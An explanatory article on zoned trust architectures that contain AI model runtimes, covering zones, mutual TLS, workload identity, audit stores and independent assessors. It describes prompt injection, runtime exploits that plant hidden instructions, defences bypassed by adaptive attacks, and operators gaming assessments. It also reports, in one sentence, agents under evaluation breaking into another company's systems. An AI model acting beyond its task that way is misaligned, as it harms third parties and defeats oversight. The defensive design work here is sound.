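# Zoned trust architectures for containing AI model runtimes

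## What is separated, and which attacks the separation is meant to stop

A zoned trust architecture divides the computers around an AI model into network zones. The machines that run the model are in one zone, the software that uses it is in another, and the people or programs that assess it work from a third. Traffic between zones can follow only listed paths. On every path, the caller must prove its identity, carry permission that is valid for one zone and one kind of request, and leave a record that nobody can alter undetected. These controls are meant to keep a failure in one part from spreading to the others.

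"Zoned trust architecture" describes a family of designs and does not appear to be the name of any standard. The idea of zones comes from government network guidance, and similar terms come from standards for industrial plants. Zero trust standards add the rule that coming from a particular network is no reason to trust a request. The designs set their boundaries differently. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for AI agents in companies, has four zones and puts the language model in one that is treated as untrusted from the start. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) places the model's computation inside a hardware enclave, a protected region that the operating system and the cloud operator cannot read, and keeps the audit log outside it.

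### Who distrusts whom

The *model runtime* is the machines and processes that load a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), compute its outputs and, for an agent, execute its commands. The *application* is the software that sends requests to the runtime and uses the outputs. An *assessor* is a person, organisation or program that tests or audits the runtime, and should be independent of the runtime and its operator.

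An application has good reason to distrust its runtime, because attackers do break into runtimes. In November 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, and ran code on a server at NEAR AI, the AI arm of the NEAR Protocol. According to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026), the attacker then reached an internal system behind a deprecated chat feature, downloaded account details of about 100 users, and opened 18 agents on an older deployment along with their chat histories and logs. The attacker could also have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in the "confidential" mode. Other serving programs have such flaws too. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), on consumer systems for serving models, cites one in vLLM that lets a malicious request run code on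 the server, and one in SGLang that a malicious model file triggers.

An attacker who takes over a model runtime can manipulate its output as well as steal data. SC Media's *Nvidia NemoClaw vulnerability allows full control of AI agent’s local model server* describes a flaw that could let a malicious website take over the model server behind a developer's agent and add hidden instructions to every message the agent sent. The agent might then write insecure code even if the application itself had no flaws. A runtime that no outsider has compromised may also act beyond its task, as agents under evaluation at OpenAI did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

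The runtime should distrust the application for a different reason. Even an honest application can pass on text written by an attacker, because it builds each prompt from its own instructions, the user's input and material such as retrieved documents. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 studies of AI models offered as a service, point out that current models have no mechanism that enforces the difference between these inputs, which all arrive as tokens in one sequence. An instruction hidden in a document may therefore steer the model (*prompt injection*), and the request that carries it will come from the right program with the right credentials. The distrust must also cover the model's output. NCC Group, a security consultancy, advises treating the output of any model that reads untrusted data as untrusted.

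Secrecy is another reason for separation. In Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, the model's owner wants to hide the weights, the data's owner wants to hide the inputs and outputs, and neither wants to rely on the other parties. A third company may run the hardware. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* relies on the platform operator for availability and a correct launch, but denies it access to unencrypted weights, model keys and the decrypted memory of the running service.

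An assessor who takes the operator's word for which model is running, or for what the logs contain, has verified little, because the operator gains from a good result. The evidence for this worry is indirect. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit of nine commercial providers in mid-2024, in which 11 of 31 endpoints gave outputs that differed statistically from those of the reference weights they claimed to serve. Those findings concern paying customers, and a difference in outputs does not prove an intent to deceive. But an assessor who sees only outputs is in the same position as those customers. Researchers have hardly studied dishonest providers. Of the 70 attack and measurement studies that Zhou and colleagues coded, two looked at providers that misreport what they serve. The operator should also distrust the assessor, since anyone who steals an assessor's account gains a route into the runtime.

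### A document assistant

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers employees' questions from its contracts, reports and letters. Its *application zone* holds the web page and the program that builds prompts. The *runtime zone* holds the model servers and the processes that carry out the model's commands. The *tool-and-data zone* holds the document store, a search index and a gateway that fetches documents. An outside firm tests the assistant from an *assessor zone*, and a separate *audit store* keeps the records.

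A zone in this sense is a group of systems under one security policy, reachable from outside only through listed crossings. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Baseline security requirements for network security zones* (2021) has much the same idea, "a networking environment with a well defined perimeter and connection points", and names a person or body accountable for each zone. A *crossing* is a permitted path between two zones, with a stated direction, caller and purpose. The assistant needs five kinds:

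- from the application to the runtime, to send a prompt and receive the answer;
- from the runtime to the gateway, to search for and read documents;
- from the assessor to the runtime, to send test prompts;
- from the assessor to the audit store, to read records;
- from every zone to the audit store, to add records but never to change them.

No crossing leads from the runtime to the internet, and none leads from the runtime into the assessor zone.

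Other vocabularies have terms close to *crossing*. The International Society of Automation's industrial standard (ISA, 2020) uses *conduit* for a group of communication channels that connect two or more zones and share security requirements. *Cloud network security zones* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2023) uses *zone interface point* for a point that all data between two zones must pass through. Such a point checks the source, destination and type of service, authenticates the parties, verifies that nobody has modified or replayed the traffic, filters content, supports auditing and hides the zone's internal layout. It works in both directions, so it is broader than a crossing as defined here.

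Boundaries between zones do little to protect systems in the same zone from each other. In the Canadian scheme, traffic within an ordinary "operations zone" flows mostly without restriction, so an intruder on one of the assistant's model servers might reach the next without crossing a zone boundary. Designers can choose how finely to divide a system. Microsoft (2026) describes the undivided extreme in edge AI, where models run on the customer's own equipment. In its account, prompt injection or a malicious firmware update can occur in the same environment that stores the model, the customer's data, the credentials and the access to physical machinery.

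### Certificates, tokens and audit records

When a request reaches the gateway from the runtime zone, its network address is poor evidence of which program sent it. Better evidence is a *certificate*, a small file signed by an issuer that both sides trust to confirm that a public key belongs to a name. The holder proves the name is its own by using the matching private key, without revealing that key. When the name belongs to a running program, rather than a person or a network address, the program has a *workload identity*. Ordinary web encryption, TLS, usually proves only the server's identity. In *mutual TLS* (mTLS), both ends use certificates to prove their identities before they exchange data.

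A name does not identify the code running behind it, so a distant party can use *remote attestation* to check the code before handing over anything valuable. The hardware signs a statement about which code is running, and the party checks that statement. In a design that NVIDIA describes, an attestation service makes this check before it releases the keys that decrypt the model. Attestation does not measure the code's quality, however. The Block quotes NEAR AI as saying after its breach that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host but not from a vulnerability in the software inside.

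A caller's *authority* is what it may do, as distinct from who it is. Programs usually carry authority in a *token*, a piece of data that the caller presents with a request. A *bearer token* works for whoever holds it. Many API keys work this way, which is why it mattered that two NEAR AI customers' keys appeared in logs. A *sender-constrained token* works only with a private key that its rightful user holds, so a thief who copies the token alone cannot use it.

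*Zone-scoped authority* is permission that is valid only in a named zone and for named operations. Suppose an employee in sales asks the assistant about a supplier's notice period. The application passes her permission to read sales contracts to the runtime, the runtime passes it to the gateway, and the gateway fetches the file. This is *authority forwarding*, in which one service passes on permission, or acts on another's, when it calls the next. *Attenuation* is the rule that a service may narrow the authority it forwards but never widen it, so the runtime may reduce "sales contracts" to a single contract but may not add the payroll. The gateway needs particular care because it can read every document in the company and must limit each request to what the caller is permitted to read. A *confused deputy* is a program that someone induces to use its own greater authority for a caller who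 lacks it.

Each of these calls should leave an *audit record*. The *audit log* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines such a log as a chronological record of system activities. The definitions under NIST's *audit trail* also require enough detail to reconstruct the events around an operation from start to result. CSF Tools' *03.03.02*, which reproduces a NIST requirement, says a record must include the type, time, place, source and outcome of the event and the identity of those involved. The sales question should therefore leave at least three records, one each from the application, the runtime and the gateway, with something that links them.

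An *append-only audit store* accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or remove old ones undetected. *Write-once storage* (WORM, for "write once, read many") does this in the storage system, which prevents anyone from altering or deleting an object until its retention period ends.

### The attacks

| Attack class | What happens | Mechanism that should answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Movement between machines | An intruder on one machine uses it to reach others | Zones with listed crossings only |
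| Impersonation of a service | A program poses as the runtime, the gateway or another service | Workload identities and mutual TLS; remote attestation where the code matters too |
| Interception in transit | Someone on the network reads or alters messages between services | The encryption and integrity checks of mutual TLS |
| Theft or replay of credentials | An attacker copies a token or key, or sends a captured request again | Short-lived and sender-constrained tokens; replay checks |
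| Unauthorised outbound traffic | A compromised runtime sends out weights, documents or attacks on others | No outbound path except the listed crossings |
| Alteration of logs | An intruder or insider edits or deletes records | An append-only audit store outside the other zones; write-once storage |
| Misuse of a privileged intermediary | A caller induces a service with wider authority to act for it | Zone-scoped authority, with attenuation at every step |
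| Interference with an assessment | The operator or the runtime shows the assessor a different model, or withholds or edits results | A separate assessor zone with its own credentials; remote attestation; direct access to the audit store |

Real attacks tend to need several of these at once. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) describes one with three steps. Ollama is a popular program for running models locally, and its API requires no authentication by default. The attacker first uploads a model file that declares more data than it contains. When he asks the server to build a model from the file, the server reads past the end of its buffer into neighbouring memory, which may hold API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. He then has the server upload the finished model, including the leaked memory, to a registry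 he controls. Requiring authentication would have stopped a stranger at the first step, and restricting outbound traffic would have blocked the last, but neither would have fixed the faulty code.

The table also omits many attacks. Some use a permitted crossing as its designer intended. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which researchers recovered one layer of OpenAI production models for less than $20 by sending ordinary queries, which no firewall would have blocked, and studying the probabilities returned. Others stay inside the runtime zone, where one customer can time the server's responses to guess at another's prompts. A single service can also face several attacks at once. The same review outlines a document-retrieval application in which a poisoned web page hijacks the model, the model sends its context to the attacker, another customer recovers the system prompt by timing responses,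 and a reseller secretly substitutes a cheaper model.

### What the evidence can show

Most writing about these architectures consists of design documents. A design shows that somebody has thought the problem through, and it gives builders something to check a system against, but it cannot show that they followed it or that following it helped. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells readers that following its zoning document alone does not adequately secure an IT environment.

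A proof is stronger but narrower, since it holds only under its assumptions. Cryptographic methods for hiding prompts from a provider, for instance, cover a provider that tries to read the prompts but not one that misreports what it serves. Assumptions also fail when someone builds a proven part into a larger system. Zhou and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on what a model's outputs reveal about any one training record. That limit no longer holds once the surrounding filters leak the same information. None of their 120 studies evaluated how mechanisms at different layers work together, which is a problem for zoned architectures because they combine such mechanisms.

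Laboratory tests cover only the attacks that the testers tried. Nasr and colleagues, whose work the same review describes, adapted attacks to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and got past all twelve. Their success rates were above 90% against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had reported rates near zero. The test setting also matters, and only 15 of the 50 defences in the review were tested on a production service, compared with 45 of the 70 attack and measurement studies.

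Surveys of running systems are the only way to learn how common a weakness is. One audit of 17 commercial providers in late 2024 found that eight cached prompts and that seven of those shared the cache between users. This figure measures exposure, not how often anyone exploited it, and the same is true of the estimate of more than 300,000 Ollama servers open to the memory flaw.

A single incident report proves that a failure can happen outside a laboratory, and often shows the route in detail. It doesn't show how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many similar systems withstood attack or how many intrusions went unnoticed. The company that suffered the breach often writes the report itself. NEAR AI, for example, reported that it found no indication of access to stored private chats, and the public account of that finding rests on the company's own investigation.

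## How published designs draw the zones

Zoning comes from industrial security. Under the IEC 62443 standard, the owner of a plant divides its control systems into zones, lists the conduits between them, assesses the risk to each zone and conduit, and sets a target security level for each. These levels range from protection against accidental misuse to protection against attackers with specialist skills and large resources. Systems may share a zone because they have the same function, operators or location, or because their failure would do similar harm.

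Zero trust came from office networks, and Google's BeyondCorp was an early version. Silverlock summarises BeyondCorp's argument in *The Agent Access Model*, writing that a request from inside the company network should be treated no better than one from the open internet, and that access should depend on the user's identity and the device's health. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) set out the general model for NIST in *Zero Trust Architecture*, published as Special Publication (SP) 800-207.

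In that model, a *policy decision point* evaluates requests and *policy enforcement points* apply its decisions. According to Tetrate, a company that sells software for connecting services, the decision point contains a policy engine, which decides whether a caller may use a resource, and a policy administrator, which works with the enforcement points to put the decision into effect. These components communicate on a control plane, separate from the data plane that carries application traffic. In the document assistant, an enforcement point in front of the gateway would hold each request for a contract until the decision point had allowed or denied it.

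A companion publication, SP 800-207A, applies the model to applications whose parts run in several clouds. NIST says that gateways, workload identities and small proxies beside each service (*sidecars*) enforce the same policies wherever a service runs.

Zoning is compatible with zero trust, although it groups systems partly by location. NIST describes the aim of zero trust as removing implicit trust based *only* on network location, affiliation or ownership. A policy may still grant only partial access because of where a request comes from, according to a passage of SP 800-207 that appears in Cloudflare's *Everything you need to know about NIST’s new guidance in “SP 1800-35”*. Being in the right zone can therefore be necessary for access, but it is never enough. The assistant's gateway would refuse a program in the runtime zone that had no valid certificate, as well as a stolen certificate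 presented from outside that zone.

SP 800-207A allows both checks. Help Net Security's *Access control in cloud-native applications in multi-location environments (NIST SP 800-207)* lists network-tier and identity-tier policies among the publication's recommendations. Tetrate, whose founding engineer Zack Butcher co-wrote the publication, describes the draft's core concept as "identity-based segmentation". This approach sets boundaries by the names of programs rather than their IP addresses, which change too often in cloud systems to be good labels. A runtime zone could then consist of every program with a runtime identity, whatever machine it runs on.

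### Three recent AI designs

The four zones of *VeriWeave Govern* follow an action from proposal to execution. The *planner zone* contains the language model, along with any retrieval component or program that coordinates several agents. The planner submits each proposal as a form, not free text, with fields that include the action, resource, purpose and evidence. The *context zone* supplies the caller's identity and role, the sensitivity of the data, and the approved policies and evidence. A fixed program in the *governance zone* decides on the proposal, and the tools and human approvers in the *execution zone* act only on its explicit decision.

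The program denies an action if any matching rule prohibits it. Otherwise, it sends the action to a person for review if a matching rule requires review, if required evidence is missing or unacceptable, or if no rule matches. It allows the action only when none of these conditions holds. Adding permissive rules therefore cannot override a prohibition, and an agent cannot gain permission by withholding evidence.

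The designers tested this logic on 60,000 synthetic cases. The program gave the right answer in 98.9% of them and never allowed an action that it should have denied or sent to review. When they removed the evidence requirement, it wrongly allowed 28.7% of cases. The good result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules that generated the right answers contained the same ideas about evidence and review as the program. In a second test, two people independently judged 150 cases drawn up from EU and Austrian law. The program agreed with them on 80% and sent the other 30 cases to review, although both people would have allowed them. Gemma 4 31B, a language model deciding without fixed rules, agreed with them on 97.3% and also wrongly allowed none.

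These tests cover the decisions but not the boundaries between the zones. The designers did not model an attacker who takes over the governance program's host, the identity provider, the signing keys or the policy repository.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) divides the system by function. A reasoning plane decides whether an agent may act, and the network, identity, endpoint (the machine on which the action runs) and data planes carry out the decision. Planes differ from zones in that one crossing can involve all five planes. If the assistant's runtime asked for a contract, the reasoning plane would decide whether to allow the request. The network plane would then open the connection to the gateway, the identity plane would issue a short-lived credential, the endpoint plane would check the runtime's machine, and the data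 plane would limit the search to permitted documents.

Tallam argues for a single decision because each of the four planes has information about only part of the action. An agent may have permission to read a confidential document and to send an outside message, but not to read the document and then send the message. Four separate checks could pass every step of that sequence. The reasoning plane has access to the agent's plan, the earlier actions in the session and the chain of people and programs that delegated authority to the agent. Besides allowing or denying a request, it can narrow the request, ask a person or roll back a completed action.

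By default, an action stops if any required plane cannot do its part. But for low-stakes actions, a policy may let the data plane run its check afterwards and roll the action back if the check fails. That exception seems risky for reading documents, since nobody can roll back a disclosure. Tallam measured the core of the policy engine, which made decisions in a few microseconds, but has not tested a full system against a live agent benchmark. The arguments for the architecture's correctness are also informal, not proofs.

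Zhou and colleagues draw five boundaries between parties to a commercial service who have reason to distrust each other. The first separates the customer from the service's interface, and the second separates customers who share servers. The third runs through the model's context, the text it processes for one request. The fourth separates the customer from the provider, and the fifth separates the provider from its suppliers of data, models and software.

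The boundary inside the context separates the developer's instructions, the user's input and third-party material, in descending order of privilege. Current models cannot enforce those differences, so this is the only one of the five boundaries with no enforcement point. A designer has to place the check at the next boundary, where the model's output would become an action. *VeriWeave Govern* and Tallam's architecture both do this by treating that output as a proposal.

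Which zones a company can draw depends on how it obtains its model. With a public API, the provider controls the model, the servers and the interface. The company behind the document assistant could zone its own application and documents, but would have to trust the provider with the runtime zone. In a private deployment, the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits.

| Design | Zones or boundaries | Trusted parts | What may cross | Who or what decides |
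|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VeriWeave Govern* | Planner, context, governance, execution | Governance program, identity source, keys, policy repository, evidence connectors | Proposed actions in fixed fields; evidence; decisions | The governance program, or a person after review |
| Tallam | Reasoning, network, identity, endpoint and data planes | The reasoning plane | Actions that the reasoning plane has approved and the other planes can carry out | The reasoning plane |
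| Zhou and colleagues | Customer and interface; customer and customer; inside the context; customer and provider; provider and supplier | Varies with who runs each layer | Prompts, answers, timing signals, claims about the model and the bill, suppliers' data and software | No single component, and nothing inside the context |

### Identity checks and missing paths

Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) ranks identity above the network. It recommends that every workload have its own cryptographic identity and that each service accept connections only from callers listed in its policy. A compromised build server then cannot query a production database, even if a network path connects them. Segmentation can still limit the damage, but Anthropic calls it "a backstop".

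A month later, Anthropic published *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), a guide that groups controls into three tiers. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) reports the same ranking there and explains that an attacker who reaches a network boundary will pass through it if the services on the other side accept any caller. The lowest tier, which even small deployments should meet, includes identity-based isolation. The middle tier adds a separate sandbox for each agent, and the highest adds confidential computing. Pomerium sells identity-aware access software, so it has a commercial interest in this ranking.

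Abrams (2026), writing for Akamai, which sells segmentation software, puts more weight on the network and argues that unauthorised paths should not exist. But Abrams also wants policies tied to a program's cryptographic identity instead of its IP address, and Anthropic's April advice prefers "network paths that do not exist" to paths that are merely inconvenient, so the two positions are close. Both expect attackers with AI to work patiently through tedious obstacles such as rate limits. Removing every path through a zone boundary therefore creates a real barrier, rather than one more hop for an intruder to work through.

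When nobody needs a path, removing it is better than checking identity on it. The identity check is software, and a flaw in the receiving program may let an attacker in before the check runs. Removing the path also protects a service whose owner forgot to switch the check on. But the assistant's runtime has to reach the gateway, and a rule that admits the whole runtime zone cannot distinguish the retrieval process from an intruder's program on another server in that zone. An identity check can distinguish them unless the intruder has also taken over the retrieval process and its key. Designers therefore have good reason to remove every unneeded path and check identity on the rest. Anthropic says it ordered its advice by which controls it had seen keep working and which it had seen degrade, which is relevant experience but not a comparative test.

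### A default-deny matrix for the document assistant

In a *default-deny* system, the enforcement points refuse every call that the designers have not listed. Counting the audit store as a zone, the document assistant has five zones and 20 possible one-way paths between them. Its five kinds of crossing open seven of these paths, because the other four zones all write to the store and the assessor reads from it over the same path it uses to write. In the matrix below, the direction shows which zone opens the connection, and the answer returns on the same connection.

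| Caller | Direction | Identity | Authority | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that builds prompts | Application to runtime | Its own workload identity | Request an answer for one named employee, within her reading rights | Application and runtime: request number, employee, model version, outcome |
| Retrieval process | Runtime to gateway | Its own workload identity, with the request number and employee | Search and read the documents that the forwarded permission covers; no writing | Gateway: document, employee, caller, whether it allowed the request |
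| Test program | Assessor to runtime | An identity from the assessor's own issuer | Send test prompts and receive answers; no access to settings, weights or commands | Runtime and assessor: prompt, answer, model version |
| Named auditor | Assessor to audit store | A personal identity from the same issuer | Read and copy records; no changes or deletions | Audit store: who read what, and when |
| Log writer in each zone | Every zone to audit store | A separate identity for each zone | Add entries under that zone's name; no reading, changes or deletions | Audit store: entry, writer, time of receipt |

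OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to verify both that a credential is valid and on whose behalf the agent is acting. The second row therefore includes both the retrieval process and the employee. If it included only the retrieval process, the gateway could not determine whether a question came from sales or payroll.

The 13 closed paths matter as much as the seven open ones. The application cannot access the document store directly, even if a developer would find that faster. The gateway cannot open connections to the runtime. The runtime cannot read the audit store, because a hijacked agent could use it to look up other employees' questions and learn which of its own actions were recorded.

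Real deployments need more rows than this to cover the people who install new models, repair servers and update software. These callers often hold the widest authority. If designers leave them out of the matrix, administrators will probably get a general-purpose route around it.

The matrix also applies to each call separately. Suppose an employee may read the contracts of two competing suppliers and asks the assistant to draft a letter to one of them. Both reads are legitimate, but the letter may reveal the other supplier's prices. Only a rule that depends on the earlier reads could catch this. Tallam gives an example of such a rule, which bars an agent that has retrieved one customer's records from retrieving another's in the same session.

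### The assessor zone

A separate network zone gives an assessor little protection if the operator's staff administer it. Whoever administers the assessor's machines can read its test prompts in advance, and whoever administers its accounts can act in its name. The outside firm that tests the document assistant should therefore run its own machines, employ its own administrators and issue its own credentials. The runtime would accept those credentials only for sending test prompts.

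The company also needs protection from the firm. If someone steals an assessor's account, the company must be able to close the crossing at once. But the company could also use that power to end an awkward test, so each closure should leave a record the assessor can read.

The assessor's access should not allow it to change the runtime. An assessor that can alter settings could cause the faults it reports, and the operator could plausibly blame any bad result on the test. Test prompts carry a less obvious risk because they may cause the runtime to fetch documents. If the gateway lets the runtime read real contracts on the assessor's behalf, the outside firm gains access to confidential files. Using invented contracts, and authorizing the assessor to read only those, avoids this.

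Strong identification has a cost too, since it tells the runtime which prompts are tests. A dishonest operator could send those prompts to a better model. Zhou and colleagues define honest service in a way that exposes the problem. For every input *x* in the workload, the outputs of the system that actually answers, *S*, must stay close to those of the contracted model, *M\**:

*D*(*S*(*x*), *M\**(*x*)) ≤ *ε*

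Here *D* measures the difference between the two distributions of complete outputs, and *ε* is the tolerance. The bill must also match the published price for the tokens used. If an assessor's prompts are recognisable, the assessor has evidence only about those prompts. The assessor could send other prompts through ordinary employee accounts, which would need an eighth path, from the assessor zone to the application. This would also test the prompts that the application builds, which direct tests of the runtime miss. Remote attestation can provide evidence about the model itself, but the assessor cannot add it alone. Zhou and colleagues reviewed cryptographic and hardware protections against a provider, and none of them can work without the provider's cooperation.

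An operator that holds the only key for signing records in the audit store can rewrite the history and sign it again, while an assessor that holds the only key could forge evidence against the operator. It is safer to give each zone a key for its own entries and regularly send the assessor a fingerprint of the whole log to keep elsewhere. *VeriWeave Govern* similarly notes that chaining its log entries together cannot stop an attacker with full control of the store from rewriting everything, unless a checkpoint is signed or kept out of the attacker's reach. The keys that decrypt records need to be handled separately, because an auditor may need to see that someone opened a contract without needing to read the contract itself.

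A log that cannot be altered may still be false or incomplete. In Tallam's architecture, the reasoning plane produces the evidence record and the other planes add what they did, so if the reasoning plane makes a bad decision, it also produces the main record of that decision. An assessor can compare records if the application, the runtime and the gateway each keep their own. If the gateway recorded a read but the runtime has no record of requesting it, one of the two records is wrong.

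In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedding evaluators does not by itself determine who issues their accounts, which logs they may read or who holds the keys. An embedded evaluator who logs in through the company's identity provider and reads logs that the company has exported still depends on the company for evidence.

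### A policy service that every zone shares

*VeriWeave Govern* and Tallam's architecture each concentrate decisions in a single service. This makes the rules easier to inspect and lets the service consider a whole sequence of actions. It also makes every zone depend on the same component, so the zones no longer fail independently.

The simplest failure is an outage of the policy service. If the enforcement points refuse all calls while it is down, the document assistant stops, and the assessor loses access when the logs may be especially interesting. If they let calls through, an attacker can remove the controls by overloading the service. Tallam excludes denial of service from the threat model. *VeriWeave Govern* reports that one copy of its service handled 40,040 requests, up to 32 at a time, without a failure, but leaves tests with several copies to later work.

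A takeover of the policy service is worse, because an attacker who controls it can approve his own requests without breaking through any boundary. He might let the runtime read the payroll, and the log would show the read as properly approved. Tallam assumes that the reasoning plane is trustworthy when listing the threats that the architecture stops. *VeriWeave Govern* makes the same assumption about its governance program in its tests, so neither set of results can show how much the other zones would protect after a takeover.

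An honest mistake can spread in the same way, since one faulty rule takes effect in every zone at once. To guard against this, *VeriWeave Govern* lets operators test a new policy on stored cases before it takes effect and inspect every action that it would newly allow, deny or send to review. They can also run the service in *shadow mode*, in which it evaluates real requests without blocking any.

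To limit the damage from a takeover of the central policy service, each receiving service can keep a short list of permitted callers and operations that the policy service can narrow but never extend. For example, the gateway might have its own rule that the runtime can never read payroll files, so it would refuse such a request even if the policy service falsely approved it. Somebody then has to keep this second set of rules consistent with the first. The audit store and the assessor zone should go further and keep their access rules out of the operator's policy service, because the operator could otherwise use that service to shut the assessor out.

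These local rules still depend on identifying the caller. If all zones accept certificates from one issuer, an attacker who takes over that issuer can pose as any caller the matrix permits.

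## How two services prove their identity to each other

All seven open paths in the document assistant's matrix begin with an identity check. On the path from application to runtime, the program that builds prompts calls a model server, and each must prove that it holds the private key for a certificate the other accepts. In TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, they do this in a *handshake*, a short exchange of messages before the program sends any prompt.

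### The handshake, message by message

The application is the *client*, because it opens the connection, and the model server is the *server*. Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2017), in *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3*, set out the messages in this order:

1. *ClientHello.* The application sends a fresh random number, a list of encryption algorithms and a *key share*, the public half of a temporary key.
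2. *ServerHello.* The model server picks the algorithms and returns its own random number and key share.
3. *EncryptedExtensions* and *CertificateRequest.* The model server sends its remaining settings and asks for the application's certificate. Ordinary TLS leaves out this request.
4. *Certificate* and *CertificateVerify*, from the model server. It sends its certificate, then a signature over a hash of every message so far, from the ClientHello to that certificate.
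5. *Finished*, from the model server. This is a checksum over the whole handshake up to that point, and only a holder of the session's keys can compute it.
6. *Certificate* and *CertificateVerify*, from the application. Its signature covers all the messages above and its own certificate.
7. *Finished*, from the application. Prompts and answers can now follow.

Encryption starts after the second message. If the application's temporary private number is *a* and the model server's is *b*, the key shares are *gᵃ* and *gᵇ*. Each side combines its own private number with the other's share to get *gᵃᵇ*, which an eavesdropper who has only the two shares cannot feasibly compute. Both sides derive the session's keys from this secret and a hash of the messages.

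At that stage neither side knows whom it shares the secret with. An attacker in the middle could have agreed one secret with the application and another with the model server. The signatures rule this out because each covers a hash that includes both key shares. The application would have received the attacker's share instead of the model server's, so the two sides' hashes would differ and the signature check would fail. An old signature would also fail, because each connection's new random numbers change the hash. Clients and servers also put different labels before the text they sign, so an attacker can't pass off one kind of signature as the other.

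A valid signature shows only that the sender holds the private key that matches the certificate. The application must also check that the certificate names the model server. If it accepts any certificate from the company's issuer, every program with such a certificate can pose as the model server.

After a TLS 1.3 handshake, the server can send the client a *session ticket*, which creates a shared key that lets them reconnect later without certificates. When reconnecting, the client may send data along with its first message, but TLS does not protect this early data against replay. An attacker could resend a captured prompt and make an agent repeat an action, so the runtime should refuse early data.

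### What the proofs cover

Cremers and colleagues analysed draft 21 of TLS 1.3, a near-final version, with Tamarin, a tool that either proves a property of a protocol or finds an attack on it. Their model is *symbolic*, meaning that it treats encryption and signatures as unbreakable, and Tamarin searches for ways around them. The attacker can read, insert, delete, replay and alter any message, and has some powers beyond those in the TLS specification's threat model.

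The specification claims eight properties for the handshake, and the model covers six. Four of those six ensure that the two sides end up with the same keys, nobody else has them, each run produces new ones, and each side is talking to the party it thinks it is. The other two limit the damage from a stolen certificate key. Someone who steals the application's key cannot decrypt its earlier sessions, except those that used a pre-shared key without fresh key shares. They also cannot use the stolen key to pose as the model server to the application.

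The model does not cover attacks that force both sides onto weak algorithms or older versions, or whether the parties' identities stay hidden from outsiders. Its annotated specification, *TLS 1.3 modelled in Tamarin*, adds that the model also omits error alerts and represents encrypted data records coarsely. No proof of this kind covers flaws in the programs that implement TLS. *A Cryptographic Analysis of the TLS 1.3 Handshake Protocol* (Dowling, Fischlin and colleagues, 2021) takes the complementary *computational* approach, in which a proof shows that anyone who breaks the protocol could also break one of its cryptographic building blocks. It covers both the full handshake and the one based on a pre-shared key.

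Cremers and colleagues also found a problem with client authentication. A server may ask for the client's certificate after the handshake and reject it silently, so the client cannot be sure whether the server has accepted its identity. An assessor might assume that the runtime was recording test prompts under the assessor's name when it was treating them as anonymous. Bhargavan and colleagues missed this problem in an earlier analysis because their model left out authentication after the handshake. The document assistant can avoid it by requiring the certificate during the handshake and closing the connection if the check fails.

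After the standard was final, Drucker and Gueron (2019), in *Selfie*, described a second problem, an attack on connections that use a key both parties agreed in advance, outside TLS, instead of certificates. Suppose the audit store has two copies, A and B, which share one such key, and either may call the other. A opens a connection to B to hand over new entries. An attacker on the network sends A's first message back to A, which answers as if B had called, and the attacker returns each later message in the same way. Every check succeeds because A holds the key. The attacker has read nothing, but A now has a record that B received the entries when A sent them only to itself, so B has no backup of them.

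*Searching for Selfie in TLS 1.3 with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer* traces the discovery of this attack to a gap in the published proofs. In *selfie attack*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Kobeissi (2019) found the omission unsurprising because the verification work had concentrated on more damaging attacks. That is a fair defence of the researchers, but an operator still has to know which attacks a proof excludes.

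If services A and B share a key, the key shows that a message came from one of them, but not which one. An attacker can exploit this by sending A's own messages back to it as if they came from B. Certificates prevent this if A and B have different names and A checks for B's name, because A would find its own name instead. But operators commonly give every copy of a service the same identity, in which case a copy that calls another copy could probably still be fooled this way.

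### How a program gets its certificate

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for naming programs and certifying those names. SPIRE, software that implements SPIFFE, checks facts about the machine and the process before giving a program its certificate, so nobody has to deliver a password to the program first.

SPIRE has a central server and an agent on each machine. When an agent first starts, it sends the server evidence about the machine, such as an identity document signed by the cloud provider or a proof from a security chip. The server checks the evidence and issues the agent a certificate.

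When the model server starts, it requests an identity from the local agent without presenting a secret. The agent queries the operating system to find out which process opened the connection, and collects facts such as its user account, container image or service account. An administrator has already registered which facts a process needs for each name. If the collected facts match a registered entry, the agent creates a key pair, the central server signs a certificate for it, and the agent gives both to the model server. SPIFFE calls this certificate an *SVID*, or verifiable identity document. An SVID can also be a signed token. The agent automatically obtains a new one before the old one expires.

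Each name consists of a *trust domain*, usually one organisation or environment, and a path within it, such as `runtime/model-server`. The public keys that verify a domain's certificates form its *trust bundle*. The outside firm that tests the document assistant would run its own domain and exchange bundles with the company. The runtime would accept the firm's bundle only for names in the firm's domain, so the firm could not issue itself a certificate to impersonate the program that builds prompts. Likewise, the company could not invent a test program in the firm's name that anyone outside the company would accept. Separate domains therefore keep a compromised issuer from affecting every zone at once.

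An intruder with full control of a machine's operating system can feed the agent false facts or copy the keys of every program on that machine. The application and the runtime should therefore run on separate machines, even if each has its own certificate. Careless registration does similar harm. If the administrator registers "any process in this cluster" as the retrieval process, an intruder who controls any process in the cluster can get that name.

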